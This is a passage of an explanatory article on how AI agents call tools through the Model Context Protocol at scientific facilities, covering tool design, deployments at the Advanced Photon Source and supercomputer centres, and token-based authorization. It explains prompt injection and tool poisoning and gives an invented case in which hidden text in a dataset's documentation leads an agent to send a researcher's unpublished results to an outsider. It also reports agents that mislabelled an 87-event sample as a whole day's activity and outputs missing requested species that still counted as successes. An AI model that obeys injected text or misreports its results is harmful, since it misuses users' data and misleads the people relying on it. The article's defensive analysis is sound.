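# Agent interfaces in scientific workflows: how tools act for a model, where the risk enters, and how tools are registered and vetted

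## What is an agent interface, and what happens when a model calls a tool?

An agent interface is software that turns a language model's output into an operation on another system. In research, the operation may be a file transfer between two laboratories, a job on a supercomputer, a database query or the movement of a motor in an X-ray instrument. These interfaces have spread quickly since November 2024, when the AI company Anthropic introduced an open standard for them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic reports in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that the protocol's development kits have more than 400 million downloads a month, a fourfold increase within the year. Downloads include automated installations, so the figure is better evidence of growth than of the number of users.

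A language model on its own only produces text. It can write that a scientist should open the scan program and enter certain coordinates, but it cannot open the program. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes how such a model suggests a list of steps, the user carries them out one by one, and the model has to guess the results because it never receives them.

An ordinary program, called the harness, closes this gap. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of operations the model can request. If the model's reply contains a request in an agreed format, the harness passes it to other software to carry out, then adds the result to the model's next input. Each of these operations has a name and defined inputs and is called a tool, and the structured request for it is a tool call. A model that runs in this loop, choosing actions and receiving their results,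 is an agent. Claude Code and Codex are general-purpose harnesses, and some laboratories write their own.

The model therefore never acts directly on the instrument or the database. Conventional code handles every request and can refuse it, but that code will also carry out a mistaken request if it is well formed and no rule forbids it.

### One call at an X-ray nanoprobe

The Advanced Photon Source (APS) is an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, where visiting scientists bring samples to dozens of specialised instruments. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a session at one of these instruments, the 26-ID nanoprobe, which scans samples with a very narrow X-ray beam. The harness was Experiment Automation Agents, a program that APS staff developed for work with images.

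The user had overview images of a patterned device with a roughly diagonal interface (here a physical boundary in the sample, not software) and asked the agent to start a fine scan around the centre of it. The agent located the boundary in the images, fitted the line y = −2045 − 0.58x to it, put the centre at about x = 1000, y = −2624, and made a single call to a tool named `acquire_fine_scan`. The line gives y = −2625 at x = 1000, and rounding of the slope explains the difference.

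That one call involves a sequence of steps that is much the same for any tool. MCP, which Du and colleagues name as a suitable common standard between harnesses and tools, defines the sequence most precisely.

Before the user asks for anything, the harness sends a `tools/list` request to a tool server, the program that offers the tools, and the server returns an entry for each tool. According to the protocol's architecture guide, Model Context Protocol (2026), an entry contains a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which sets out the arguments, their types and which of them the tool requires. One harness can connect to many servers and merge their lists. (In MCP's terms, the harness is the "host", and it runs one "client" for each server.) Names in the merged list can collide, because two servers may each offer a tool named `search`. The specification page on this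 subject, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), advises harnesses to add a server identifier to the name. The APS includes the location in the name itself, as in `aps2idd.acquire_image` for a tool at its 2-ID-D instrument.

The harness then places the descriptions in the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes. The descriptions are usually all the information the model has about the tools, since the code stays on the server. Suppose a tool was described as centring its scan on the given coordinates, but its code used them as a corner. The model would write a correct call and the beam would scan the wrong area, with no error message. Du and colleagues also warn that large numbers of tools or very long schemas can fill the context and make the model perform worse.

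Next the model writes the call. In the chat format that many model providers share, this is a message with an empty text field and a list of calls, each with an identifier, a function name and a string of arguments. The harness translates the call into a request to the server. Du and colleagues give the coordinates of the fine-scan call but not its text, so the request below is an illustration in MCP's format. Its argument names are invented, and it omits the version and capability fields that every real request carries.

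```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "acquire_fine_scan",
    "arguments": {
      "x_center": 1000,
      "y_center": -2624
    }
  }
}
```

The harness can stop and ask a person before it sends the model's tool call to the server. The first version of the standard, Model Context Protocol (2024), recommended that a human always be able to deny a call, and the current version keeps the wording. Both versions use the word "SHOULD", which in technical standards marks a recommendation and not a requirement, so a harness that sends every call straight to the server can still conform to the protocol.

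Until recently, the harness and server also had to open a session before they could exchange calls. The July 2026 release changed several authorization rules and removed sessions, so each request is now independent (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a server needs to connect one call with the next, for instance because a database transaction is still open, it returns an identifier that the model copies into its next call. The model can therefore see how the calls are linked and is partly responsible for keeping them linked.

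When the request arrives, the tool server at 26-ID runs the data acquisition through the instrument's native control protocol. The measurements stream to another computer, where a neural network reconstructs images and a second program stitches them together. The agent does not directly control that computer. It asks for one scan, and conventional software works out the lower-level steps. Du and colleagues recommend this design in general, because a single tool that acquires an image at a given place is safer and more predictable than separate tools for motors, shutter and detector that the model has to call in the right order.

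Finally, the result goes back into the context. An MCP result holds one or more items of content, such as text or an image, and a flag that marks failure. If the request is malformed or names a tool that does not exist, the server instead returns a protocol error, which a model can seldom fix. If the tool fails because of the values it was given, such as a departure date in the past, the server returns an ordinary result with an explanation. The harness should show this to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again.

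Scientific instruments complicate this last step in two ways. First, many model interfaces accept only text as a tool's result, but a scan produces an image. One solution at the APS is for the tool to return the location of an image file, which the harness loads and adds to the conversation as a separate message. If the harness forwarded the encoded image as text, the model would receive a long run of near-random characters and no image. Second, scans can last minutes or hours, but the common chat format expects a reply to each call before the conversation continues. Du and colleagues describe a harness that returns an interim reply with a job number and the status "executing", lets the user and the agent continue, and delivers the real result later in a new message.

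The fine-scan session, a demonstration by the people who built the system, shows that an English sentence can become a correct instrument command by this route. Du and colleagues give no success rate for such requests, so the session doesn't show how often an agent picks the wrong feature in an image.

### Tools, resources, prompts, and the words for what surrounds them

An MCP server can offer resources and prompts as well as tools. A resource is data that gives the model background, such as the contents of a file. A prompt is a reusable template for a request. A server for a database might offer a tool that runs queries, a resource that describes the tables, and a prompt with worked examples of good queries.

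The difference matters mainly because a different party controls each one. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the user controls prompts (for example, by choosing one from a menu), the application controls resources, and the model controls tools. The model can therefore call a tool without any person having chosen that operation, unless the harness requires approval first. Resources also deserve some caution, since they enter the same context as everything else the model reads.

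The vocabulary for whole packages is less settled. The following table gives the meanings that are most useful for keeping them apart.

| Kind of interface | What it consists of | What carries out the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | A program that offers tools to agents, most often through MCP | The server's code, on the user's computer or a remote one |
| Connector | A link between an agent and an existing service, usually through the user's account | The existing service, such as a file store or mail system |
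| Skill | A folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts | The agent, using whatever tools and scripts its harness allows |
| Plugin | In 2023, a typed description of a remote web service; now usually an installable bundle | Depends on what the bundle contains |

These categories overlap. A connector is often a remote tool server with a login attached, and a skill may instruct the agent to call tools from several servers. Product documentation also uses the terms inconsistently. Model Context Protocol uses "connectors" for the client components inside the harness, which differs from the meaning in the table. The meaning of "plugin" varies even more. In *@Skills*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several agents and found that a plugin contains skills in one, sits beside skills as a separate category in another, and is one of seven types of extension in a third. An institution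 that writes a rule about "plugins" would need to say which of these it means.

### From reviewed plugins to open skills

OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, which ran from 2023 to 2024, were the first of three widely used designs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the development from plugins to the later designs. A plugin's developer supplied a machine-readable list of the operations a web service offered, with a type for each parameter, and the model could request only operations on that list. The code ran on the developer's servers, not on the user's computer. Every plugin had to pass a review with automated and human checks before it could appear in the store.

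Few people used plugins. Writing the list took programming skill, and the format could not describe a procedure with many steps. OpenAI stopped allowing new plugin conversations on March 19, 2024 and closed the system on April 9.

MCP, which followed that November, addressed a different problem. Each pairing of an AI application with an outside service had needed its own integration, so ten applications and twenty services could require up to 200. With a common protocol, each application and service implements the standard once, for a total of thirty implementations. MCP kept typed parameters but dropped the central store and its mandatory review. Users typically install servers from public code repositories, and a server may run on the user's computer with the same file access as the user. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.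 The transfer settled who maintains the specification but did not add a review step for the servers people build with it.

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released their format as an open standard that December. Several dozen agent products have adopted it, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. Skills are appealing because anyone who can describe a procedure in plain language can write one, whereas a tool server is software that somebody has to write, run and maintain. Yin and colleagues counted 56,804 public skills in 1,133 GitHub repositories in July 2026. Li and colleagues describe marketplaces with hundreds of thousands of packages, so the total depends on where one looks and what one counts. (Yin and colleagues are promoting their own delivery system, though that bears more on their criticism of installed skills than on the count.) The major community marketplaces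 require no security review before publication.

Li and colleagues interpret this history as a series of trade-offs in which each design became more expressive and less constrained. That seems right for the formats, but it is a less complete account of any particular laboratory, because an institution can add back the review that public marketplaces lack. The APS plans to do this for its own catalogue of tools and skills.

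### What typed arguments constrain, and what free text does not

An input schema blocks some mistaken calls if the server enforces it. If the fine-scan tool takes two numbers, a call with the words "the middle of the interface" fails before any motor moves. The schema can also require an argument or restrict it to a range. MCP requires servers to validate all inputs, and the available operations are limited to the tools on the list.

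Type checking confirms only that a value has the right form, and the model still chooses the value. A schema with two numeric fields accepts the coordinates of an empty corner of the sample as well as those of the boundary. Some tools have types that exclude almost nothing. For example, the MCP specification includes `execute_sql`, which takes a database query as a text string, so a query that deletes a table satisfies the schema as well as one that reads a row. The nanoprobe has a comparable tool, `execute_python_code`. For such tools, any real limit has to come from the permissions of the account or from the environment in which the code runs.

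The central file of a skill, `SKILL.md`, opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and describes when to use it. The harness keeps this header in the context and loads the rest of the file, which is prose, only when a task seems to call for it. In an example from Li and colleagues, a skill for PDF files contains an instruction for the agent to run an accompanying script, `extract.py`, whenever the user wants a document processed.

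For the nanoprobe, Du and colleagues list five tools, including coarse and fine scans and image segmentation, and two skills. One skill explains how to search a sample for a feature the user has described, and the other explains how to focus the instrument's X-ray optic. They say a single hardware action should be a tool, and a procedure that an experienced beamline scientist would describe as one piece of work should be a skill. In doubtful cases, they ask whether the agent would have to work out the procedure from scratch each time if it didn't have the skill.

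A skill cannot enforce anything. An instruction such as "never scan outside the sample" has an effect only if the model reads it, interprets it correctly and follows it. For this reason, Du and colleagues state that prompts and skills are not safety boundaries, and they want travel and exposure limits in firmware, in the control system or in the tool's code. They add that any scripts that come with a skill must reach the instrument through the same access-controlled interface as the harness. A script that opened its own connection to the control system would bypass every check in the tool server.

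The harm a script could do also depends on where the skill runs. Li and colleagues point out that the same `SKILL.md` runs inside a sandbox (a closed-off environment) on Anthropic's Claude API, but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code. Claude Code has since added isolation modes. The format does not require a binding statement of the files, network connections or credentials a skill needs, so a reviewer who has read the instructions may still not know whether a given sandbox is restrictive enough.

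Attackers can also exploit free text. In a prompt injection, material that an agent reads, such as a web page, data file or tool result, contains text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. This can work because the model receives the user's request and this material as text in one context, and has no reliable way to tell which parts to obey and which to treat only as information.

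According to Li and colleagues, typed interfaces partly separate instructions from data, because the model fills in defined parameters instead of taking directions from an open-ended document. This separation applies to the call the model sends, but not to the tool's description, which is prose the model reads. An attacker can hide instructions in that description, an attack called tool poisoning. Skills lack even this partial separation because their function is to give the agent instructions, so a harness cannot guard against a hostile sentence in a skill by treating the file as data.

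## Where do agents already act on research data, computers and instruments?

Agents now search scientific databases, run simulations on supercomputers, copy files between laboratories and, in a few places, operate instruments. The harm from a mistake varies widely, from a few minutes wasted on a poor search to a deletion or badly aimed X-ray exposure that may be irreversible. Most of the published evidence comes from the people who built the systems, and little of it measures how often the agents go wrong.

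### Reading data

Many research tools only look things up. Swarup Lab's *Typed tool access into real biology* describes Operon, a research application from a laboratory at the University of California, Irvine. Operon comes with twelve tool servers. Nine mainly retrieve information, such as articles from PubMed, gene-expression datasets from GEO, protein structures from the Protein Data Bank and biological pathways from KEGG. The other three can also submit a workflow to a cloud service, write files, and edit and run notebook cells.

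Swarup Lab promises that these connectors will stop models from inventing accession numbers (dataset identifiers), and gives no test results. A lookup returns a real identifier, but the model still decides what to look up and how to describe the result, so it can cite a real dataset that doesn't fit the question. The user turns on and approves each server in the settings panel. Swarup Lab doesn't mention approval for individual calls.

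In *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025), Pan, Chard and colleagues connected an agent to a wider range of services. They wrote tool servers for Globus, a service that moves files between institutions, runs functions on remote computers and indexes research data for search. Other servers report whether the supercomputers at two US centres are running, or give access to Garden, a catalogue of machine-learning models for science. Another, Rhea, creates tools on demand for bioinformatics programs. They tried the servers in four case studies, all with Claude Desktop as the harness and Claude Sonnet 4 as the model.

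In one case study, the agent summarised a day's activity on a shared file system and compared the storage of two users. The prompt specified up to 10,000 events, with no downsampling. The resulting chart, in a panel titled "Today's Lustre Activity Summary", is based on 87 events, which Pan and colleagues describe as a sample. They don't say how many events were available. The agent changed nothing on the file system, but an administrator who trusted the title might draw conclusions about a whole day from very little data.

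### Running computation

In a second case study, the agent calculated the energy gap between the highest occupied and lowest unoccupied electron orbitals in the molecules of six solvents used in battery electrolytes. This gap helps chemists estimate the voltages an electrolyte can withstand. The user supplied the starting structures and named the software and the method. The agent wrote Python functions, ran them through Globus on Polaris, a supercomputer at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, and plotted the results. Pan and colleagues found the values consistent with published ones but gave no figures for the comparison.

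The third case study used Garden. The agent chose MACE, a model that predicts the forces between atoms, and used it to relax a 32-atom copper structure, moving the atoms into their lowest-energy arrangement. It then submitted a batch of copper structures to a cluster at Argonne. The batch had 49 structures according to the main text, but 50 according to the agent's summary. The two accounts also give different final energies for the single structure, −130.71 and −131.229 electronvolts. They may describe separate runs, but Pan and colleagues don't explain the differences.

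The agent in the solvent study wrote its own code. Duangsano, Chao and colleagues (2026) took a more restrictive approach in *Agentic AI for Staged Three-Dimensional Finite-Element Tunnel Modelling*. Their tool server gives an agent 19 tools for PLAXIS 3D, a commercial program that simulates soil and underground structures. Most of the tools carry out one typed action in the vendor's scripting interface, such as adding a soil layer or generating a mesh. The server rejects any argument it doesn't recognise. An earlier version assumed a ground area of 10 by 10 metres if the agent gave none, which produced models that looked correct but were meaningless, so the agent must now supply the dimensions. One tool still accepts raw PLAXIS commands for cases the others don't cover.

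In a test on twelve tunnels in typical Bangkok soils, the full system built all twelve models in an average of 6.1 minutes each, compared with 24.6 minutes for an experienced engineer working by hand. Its predictions of maximum settlement (how far the ground surface sinks) differed from those of the engineer's models by 0.39% on average. These times exclude the hours the solver runs and the time the engineer spends on reading and review.

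These results depended on 15 skill files with soil parameters and modelling procedures. With the same model and tools but no skill files, the agent built none of the twelve, and in eleven cases it failed when it had to assign soil materials. The results also depended on the harness and model. With the same server and skills, three GPT-5.6 models in Codex completed between 50% and 92% of their attempts.

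The remaining errors came from misread specifications. Four of the system variants left out a load on the ground surface in the same problem. The tools could not detect the omission, because a model without that load is still valid. The close agreement with the engineer is also weak evidence that the simulations match the real ground. For four tunnels in sand, they gave a wider settlement trough than engineers usually measure in Bangkok.

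Duangsano and colleagues ran each configuration once per problem. They intend for an engineer to confirm any value the system assumes and to sign off on the result, but they disabled the confirmation step for the benchmark. They have not yet built their planned model of a real section of Bangkok's Orange Line, so the server is still a demonstration, though it has been measured more thoroughly than most.

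The APS, the X-ray facility with the nanoprobe, also has several agents for data analysis. Dr. XAS works with X-ray absorption spectra, and PEAR turns requests in ordinary language into scripts that reconstruct images from diffraction patterns. APEXA, for high-energy diffraction, has sixty tools, including some that control motors. It sends each request to one of five specialised agents, each with only the tools for its own work.

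All three use established software for the calculations and the model to plan and explain the work. Dr. XAS also returns the fitted curves, uncertainties and fixed assumptions, so a spectroscopist can judge the fit in the usual way instead of relying on the agent's report that the analysis succeeded.

### Moving and writing data

In the fourth case study by Pan and colleagues, the agent worked across two centres to reconstruct the evolutionary relationships of bacterial motor proteins. It checked that both centres were online, downloaded and aligned protein sequences on Polaris, and copied the aligned file to Perlmutter, a supercomputer at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California. It then used three programs across the two sites to build evolutionary trees, and plotted the trees.

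Pan and colleagues point out that researchers would normally write custom code to connect these programs. The user still had to provide much of the expertise by listing the installed software, the working directories and the settings for each program in the prompt, along with instructions for correcting a file path that differs between two parts of the Argonne system.

The prompt also named ten species, but the final output lists six. By the paper's definition, a workflow succeeds if the agent makes a workable plan, finds a tool and a computer for every step, and completes each step with permission and without an error. That definition doesn't require the result to match the request, so a tree with four species missing could still count as a success.

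Pan and colleagues report that agents sometimes recovered well from errors, for example by reading an error message and resubmitting a transfer with the correct path. Agents also repeated mistakes within a session, left tasks unfinished and drew different charts for similar requests. The case studies show that such workflows are possible, but they did not measure reliability systematically, so a facility could not use them to estimate how often a workflow would fail. Newer models may well make fewer errors, though nobody appears to have repeated these tests with them.

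Different tool servers for the same service can give an agent quite different powers. Globus now publishes its own server, with five tools for file transfer and five for remote computation. None of them is a deletion tool, but an agent can register a shell command that deletes files and run it on a remote computer. An option limits the server to either file transfer or remote computation.

Purdue University's research computing centre has written another server for Globus, with tools to rename and delete files. Purdue RCAC's *RCAC MCP Servers* also describes a server that can run any shell command on a cluster, write files, and submit or cancel jobs. Both servers act with the user's own access. The centre also offers a server that only searches an index of its documentation, so anyone can use it without logging in.

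Purdue RCAC calls all three servers working prototypes, but the systems they reach are in daily use. The developer notes for its Globus server, reproduced in Glama's *Globus MCP Server*, forbid tests from calling any tool that changes remote data or starts a computation, because the call would act on production research infrastructure. The developers test the server in memory, with no network connection. This protects users' files, but the tests never run a real transfer or deletion.

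### Driving equipment

At the APS, agents have operated two X-ray microscopes, the 26-ID nanoprobe and the 2-ID-D microprobe. An agent can choose where to scan, and it can focus an instrument by moving the optic through a range of positions and picking the one that gives the sharpest image.

A newer tool server, BAIT MCP, could extend this kind of control to many more instruments. It can read a device, change its setting or run a prepared measurement procedure on any instrument built from a software template that dozens of APS beamlines use. The control system blocks new settings while a measurement is running, but the server itself has no human approval step. Du and colleagues deliberately left approval to the harness, and they warn that a harness without an approval step will move hardware with no review.

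AutoPILOT, which the APS is still developing for three of its sectors, is more conservative. It can look up devices and procedures by itself, but it only drafts commands, and the user reviews each one before it runs.

Every beamline depends on the accelerator that supplies the X-rays, and a single control system with a few million channels runs that accelerator. The APS uses Osprey there, a platform also used at several other accelerators. Most of its work is read-only. In one case, the agent searched two years of archived data for failures in the electronics that track the beam's position. It separated brief glitches from real faults and identified the units most in need of repair. After an expert checked the procedure, staff saved it as a skill they can rerun on request.

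Another investigation falls between reading and acting, because the agent had to configure and fire a trigger to capture data that arrives too fast to archive continuously. It was looking for the source of an unwanted 60-hertz motion in the beam and found one power supply with a far stronger signal than its neighbours. Staff have scheduled an inspection.

The APS lets agents change the machine only through narrow measurement procedures. The main one measures the beam's emittance (its size and spread) in the injector that feeds the main ring. The agent chooses the configuration and starts an existing routine, which scans the magnets and fits the results. Osprey could also let an agent write its own control logic and change settings directly, but the APS allows changes only to listed channels and within set limits.

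The repair and inspection decisions are the best evidence of practical use, because staff have acted on what the agents found. Du and colleagues don't report how often the agents missed faults or raised false alarms, or how many sessions or users any of the APS systems had.

### Why facilities wrap the services they already have

Nearly all these tool servers are thin adapters that mostly translate a tool call into a request that an existing service already accepts. Pan and colleagues recommend this over building new services for agents, and *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes the same pattern. With such an adapter, a facility can give agents access to an instrument and keep its existing control software.

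Separating the harness from the instrument connection is useful mainly because models and harnesses change within weeks or months, while the connection to an accelerator has to last for years. APS staff have repeatedly replaced models and harnesses without touching the code that controls the instruments. Separation also avoids software conflicts, since some instruments still need old libraries or Python versions that a modern harness cannot use. Where instruments already share a control layer, one adapter can serve many of them, as BAIT MCP does.

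Even a thin adapter can give an agent very broad powers if it passes on everything the underlying service can do, including operations that the service's designers intended for experienced programmers. NASA Science Cloud's *What Is the Model Context Protocol?* recommends converting existing interfaces automatically for proofs of concept but warns, like Du and colleagues, against giving an agent too many tools. NASA's own servers, including one for data on the impact of floods, were still proofs of concept and "not yet ready for use". For regular use, somebody has to decide which operations an agent needs.

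### Why long jobs fit badly with tool calls

In an ordinary MCP call, the harness waits until the server replies. This suits a database lookup, but a supercomputer job may wait in a queue for hours before it starts. If the connection breaks in the meantime, the harness may be unable to determine whether the job is still running. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues list the mismatch between this kind of call and long queues among the open problems of agent interfaces for science.

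Many servers, including the Globus and Purdue servers, avoid the wait by using two tools. One submits the job and immediately returns an identifier, and the other checks the job's status. This works with any harness, but it relies on the model to check, and each check takes another call. In the evolutionary-tree study, the user's prompt told the agent to wait one minute between checks.

MCP now has a standard method for long-running jobs, called Tasks, which Model Context Protocol's *MCP Tasks* describes as a "call-now, fetch-later" pattern. Tasks was an experimental feature in November 2025 and became an official extension in the July 2026 release. Vaswani (2026) explains the current version in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*. If the harness supports the extension, the server can answer a call with a task identifier instead of a result. The harness then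 checks the status at intervals, and the server may report that the job is still running, request more information, or return the final result.

A task counts as "completed" even if the tool ran and returned an error, so a harness that checks only the status, and not the result, could mislead the user. According to Vaswani, the server acknowledges a request to cancel, but the task may still run to the end. A harness that treats the acknowledgement as proof that a scan has stopped could report this to the user while the beam is still on the sample. The July version also removed the method for listing tasks, so a harness that loses a task's identifier can't recover it through the extension.

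Lost replies are more dangerous when a job changes something. Du and colleagues stress that an unanswered request may still have reached the service. If the agent resends it, the facility could run the same job twice or expose a sample to the beam a second time. They advise having the harness check with the service before resubmitting. This works only if the service keeps a lasting record of the jobs it has accepted. Established job schedulers and transfer services already keep such records, which is another reason to build on them.

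### What is in use, and who approves it

In the table below, "demonstration" means developers have published test runs, and "in use" means staff have acted on the results or the facility describes the system as deployed. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a study of working agents in which most took only a few steps before a person intervened. The research systems vary more, and for several of them approval is either left entirely to the harness or not described.

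| System | Actions available | Does a person approve them? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operon connectors | Search databases; submit workflows, write files, run notebook cells | The user approves each server; no approval described for single calls | Available to users; no usage figures |
| Tool servers by Pan and colleagues | Search data, run code, transfer files | No approval step described | Demonstration |
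| Purdue cluster and Globus servers | Run shell commands and jobs; transfer, write and delete files | No approval step described | Usable prototypes |
| PLAXIS 3D server | Build, mesh and solve ground models | An engineer confirms assumed values and signs off; confirmation disabled in the benchmark | Demonstration |
| APS nanoprobe agent | Scan samples, segment images, run Python code | Recommended for consequential actions; not stated for the published session | In use; one session described in detail |
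| BAIT MCP | Read and set devices, run measurement procedures | Only if the harness asks | In use |
| AutoPILOT | Look up devices, draft commands | Yes, before any command runs | In development |
| Osprey at the APS | Search archives, capture diagnostic data, run injector measurements | Automatic checks on each call; no personal approval described | In use, mostly read-only |

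## On whose authority does a tool act?

Research services grant access to people and projects. A supercomputer centre gives a researcher an account and counts her jobs against her project's share of computing time. A data archive lets the members of a collaboration use its data. An agent usually has no access rights of its own on these systems, so it uses its user's. This permission is called delegated authority. Software usually holds it as a token, a string that a service accepts in place of a password.

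Letting an agent use a researcher's permissions is convenient for a facility, because it already has a record of what each researcher may do and needs no new rules for agents. But the agent then has all of the researcher's permissions unless someone restricts them, and few tasks need them all.

### Where the permission check happens

Pan and colleagues divide an agent's work into three stages. In the first, "plan", the model turns the user's request into a list of goals that are not yet tied to any machine. In the second, "resolve", the agent matches each goal with a tool, a server that offers the tool, and a computing site with the necessary software and hardware. In the third, "execute", the agent takes the steps one at a time, first requesting authorization for each through the tool server with the user's credentials. If the service grants it, the agent calls the tool.

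In their notation, a complete run looks like this:

```
W(p) = Execute( Resolve( Plan(p, L), M, S ), Φ_user )
```

Here p is the user's prompt, L the model, M the set of tool servers, S the computing sites and Φ_user the user's credentials. The credentials appear only in the last stage. An agent could therefore choose a supercomputer on which the user has no computing time, and the mistake would go undetected until the centre refused the job, perhaps after earlier steps had moved the data there.

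A bigger weakness is that the check compares the call with the user's rights, not her request. If a researcher has permission to delete a directory, a call to delete it will pass even if she didn't ask for it.

### Tokens, scopes and expiry

Most services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited rights without giving it the user's password. The harness sends the user's browser to an authorization server, which her university or a research service may run. She logs in there and agrees to a list of permissions, called scopes. The authorization server returns a one-time code, and the harness exchanges it for an access token. The harness attaches the token to its later requests, and the receiving service checks it before acting. OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth, adds a signed statement of who logged in.

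A token can carry several limits at once. The invented example below shows the contents of one that lets an agent copy a single dataset.

```json
{
  "iss": "university-login",
  "sub": "researcher-17",
  "act": { "sub": "analysis-agent" },
  "aud": "transfer-service",
  "scope": "read:/beamline/run42 write:/scratch/run42",
  "iat": 1791381600,
  "exp": 1791385200
}
```

The first field names the issuer, `sub` names the person whose rights the token carries, and `act` names the program acting for her. Only the service named in `aud`, the audience field, should accept the token. The last two fields give the times of issue and expiry in seconds, one hour apart. Many real tokens have no `act` field, and the service then cannot distinguish the agent from the researcher.

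Most access tokens work for anyone who holds them, so a short lifetime limits the damage if one leaks. To avoid a new login every hour, a harness may also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can exchange for new access tokens. This makes the refresh token the most valuable credential for an attacker to steal. Refresh tokens are hard to avoid in research work, because a job can wait in a queue for longer than an access token lasts.

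Pan and colleagues found tokens awkward to handle on a hosted tool server, which has to receive each user's token safely, renew it, and go back to the user whenever a task needs another scope. They instead ran their servers on the user's computer, with a component that manages the logins and acquires further scopes as needed. This gives users direct control over their logins. However, the agent's authority can grow during a session if the component keeps the scopes it acquired for earlier steps.

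### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its access rights at the request of someone who lacks them. Suppose a transfer server runs under a facility account that can read every project's files, and a user asks it for another group's data. The server passes on the request under its own account, which has permission, so the storage system sends the files. The facility can prevent this by making the server use each user's own token, so that the storage system checks that user's permissions and refuses the request.

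An agent can be a confused deputy even when it uses the correct user's token. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to summarise a public dataset, and the dataset's documentation contains a hidden instruction to copy her unpublished results to an outside account. The instruction's author can't access the results, but the agent can, because it acts with the researcher's token. If the agent follows the instruction, the storage system receives a valid request from a user who is allowed to read the files. Individual tokens stop a user from reaching other people's data through the agent, but they don't stop text the agent reads from directing it to misuse the user's own data.

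Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists the confused deputy first among its attacks. The entry covers proxy servers, which are tool servers that stand between a harness and another company's service. A proxy fits the role of deputy because the outside service may recognise only the proxy, not the programs that send requests through it.

### One dataset and one job

The width of a token matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a researcher wants an agent to copy one dataset, run 42, from a beamline's storage to a supercomputer and then run one analysis job on it. (The details are invented.)

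In the first arrangement, the agent holds one token, valid for six months, that covers all her file transfers and remote computing. In the second, it holds the transfer token shown above and a compute token. The compute token lets it start a single registered analysis program on run 42, with at most ten node-hours of computing time, and expires after fifteen minutes.

| What goes wrong | With the broad token | With the two narrow tokens |
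|---|---|---|
| The agent picks the wrong dataset | It can copy anything the researcher can read | The transfer service refuses |
| The agent writes to the wrong folder | It can overwrite files in any folder she can write to | It can overwrite files only in the folder for run 42 |
| The agent submits the job again and again | It can use up the project's computing time | The compute service refuses the second job, if it counts uses |
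| Hidden text in the dataset tells the agent to send other files to a stranger | It can send any file she can read, and may be able to delete the originals | It can reach only run 42 and the copy |
| Somebody obtains the token | They have the same access for up to six months | They have the narrow access for an hour or less |

With the narrow tokens, the agent could still run the right analysis on the right data with a bad setting, or damage the copy before the job reads it.

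The compute token is narrow only because it specifies a registered program. A token for "one job" that let the agent choose the code could be almost as dangerous as the broad token. Jobs on a shared cluster normally run under the user's account, so the code could read or delete anything that account can reach on the machine. The shell commands that an agent can run through the Globus tool server carry the same risk.

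A service must also be able to enforce a token's limits. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (Panta, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2026) assessed the data systems of GlueX, a nuclear physics experiment at Jefferson Lab in Virginia. It found that access to files depended on ordinary Unix permissions and group membership, with no authorization for individual datasets. The data products also had no persistent identifiers, so a token for one dataset would have had nothing stable to refer to. The laboratory has since put into production a data catalogue that could supply such identifiers. Other facilities with old file systems probably need to do the same work before they can issue narrow tokens.

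### How MCP's authorization rules developed

MCP sets rules for how harnesses and tool servers obtain and use tokens, but lets each service choose its scopes. The rules have become stricter over successive releases, and Anthropic counts the July 2026 specification as the fifth.

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) let a server label its tools as read-only or destructive. A harness can use the label to decide when to consult the user, but the label doesn't change what the tool is permitted to do. The server writes the label, so it could falsely label a deletion tool as read-only.

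The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol classified tool servers as OAuth resource servers, which accept tokens from a separate authorization server. Each tool server had to publish information that the harness could use to find the correct authorization server. The revision also required the harness to name the intended tool server when requesting a token, so that the authorization server can write that name into the token's audience field. Without a named audience, a malicious tool server could receive a general token from the harness and use it at a legitimate server that accepts the same tokens.

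The November 2025 revision added incremental consent (Model Context Protocol), so a harness can begin with few scopes and request more when a call needs them. If users read the requests before they agree, this brings MCP closer to least privilege, the rule that a program should get only the permissions its task needs. The revision also let harnesses find authorization servers through OpenID Connect's discovery method.

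The July 2026 release made six changes to authorization, described in the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The most important one addresses the mix-up attack, in which an attacker who controls one of the many authorization servers a harness may use tries to make the harness send that server a login code issued by an honest one. Before exchanging the code, the harness must now check that the issuer named in the response is the one it expected.

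This protection is incomplete. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, authorization servers "SHOULD" include their name in the response, and the harness only has to check the name if it is there. The maintainers expect a later version to require harnesses to reject responses without a name.

A harness must now keep a separate set of identifying credentials for each authorization server and never present them to a different one. If a tool server moves to a new authorization server, the harness has to register again. The release also deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a harness register itself automatically with an authorization server it has not used before, in favour of Client ID Metadata Documents. The old method will keep working for at least twelve months. The remaining changes cover details such as refresh tokens and how scopes build up when a harness requests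 more of them.

The same release removed sessions, and the identifiers that now link calls pass through the model. They can end up in transcripts or in calls to other servers, so a tool server should not treat an identifier as proof of permission. If it returned a stored result to anyone who supplied the right identifier, one user's agent could collect another user's data.

In early September 2026, Granados still listed the July specification as the latest. Most of these revisions stop the wrong party from receiving or using a token. Apart from incremental consent, they do little to narrow the tokens, so a facility could follow every rule and still issue the six-month token from the example.

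### What research facilities have built and proposed

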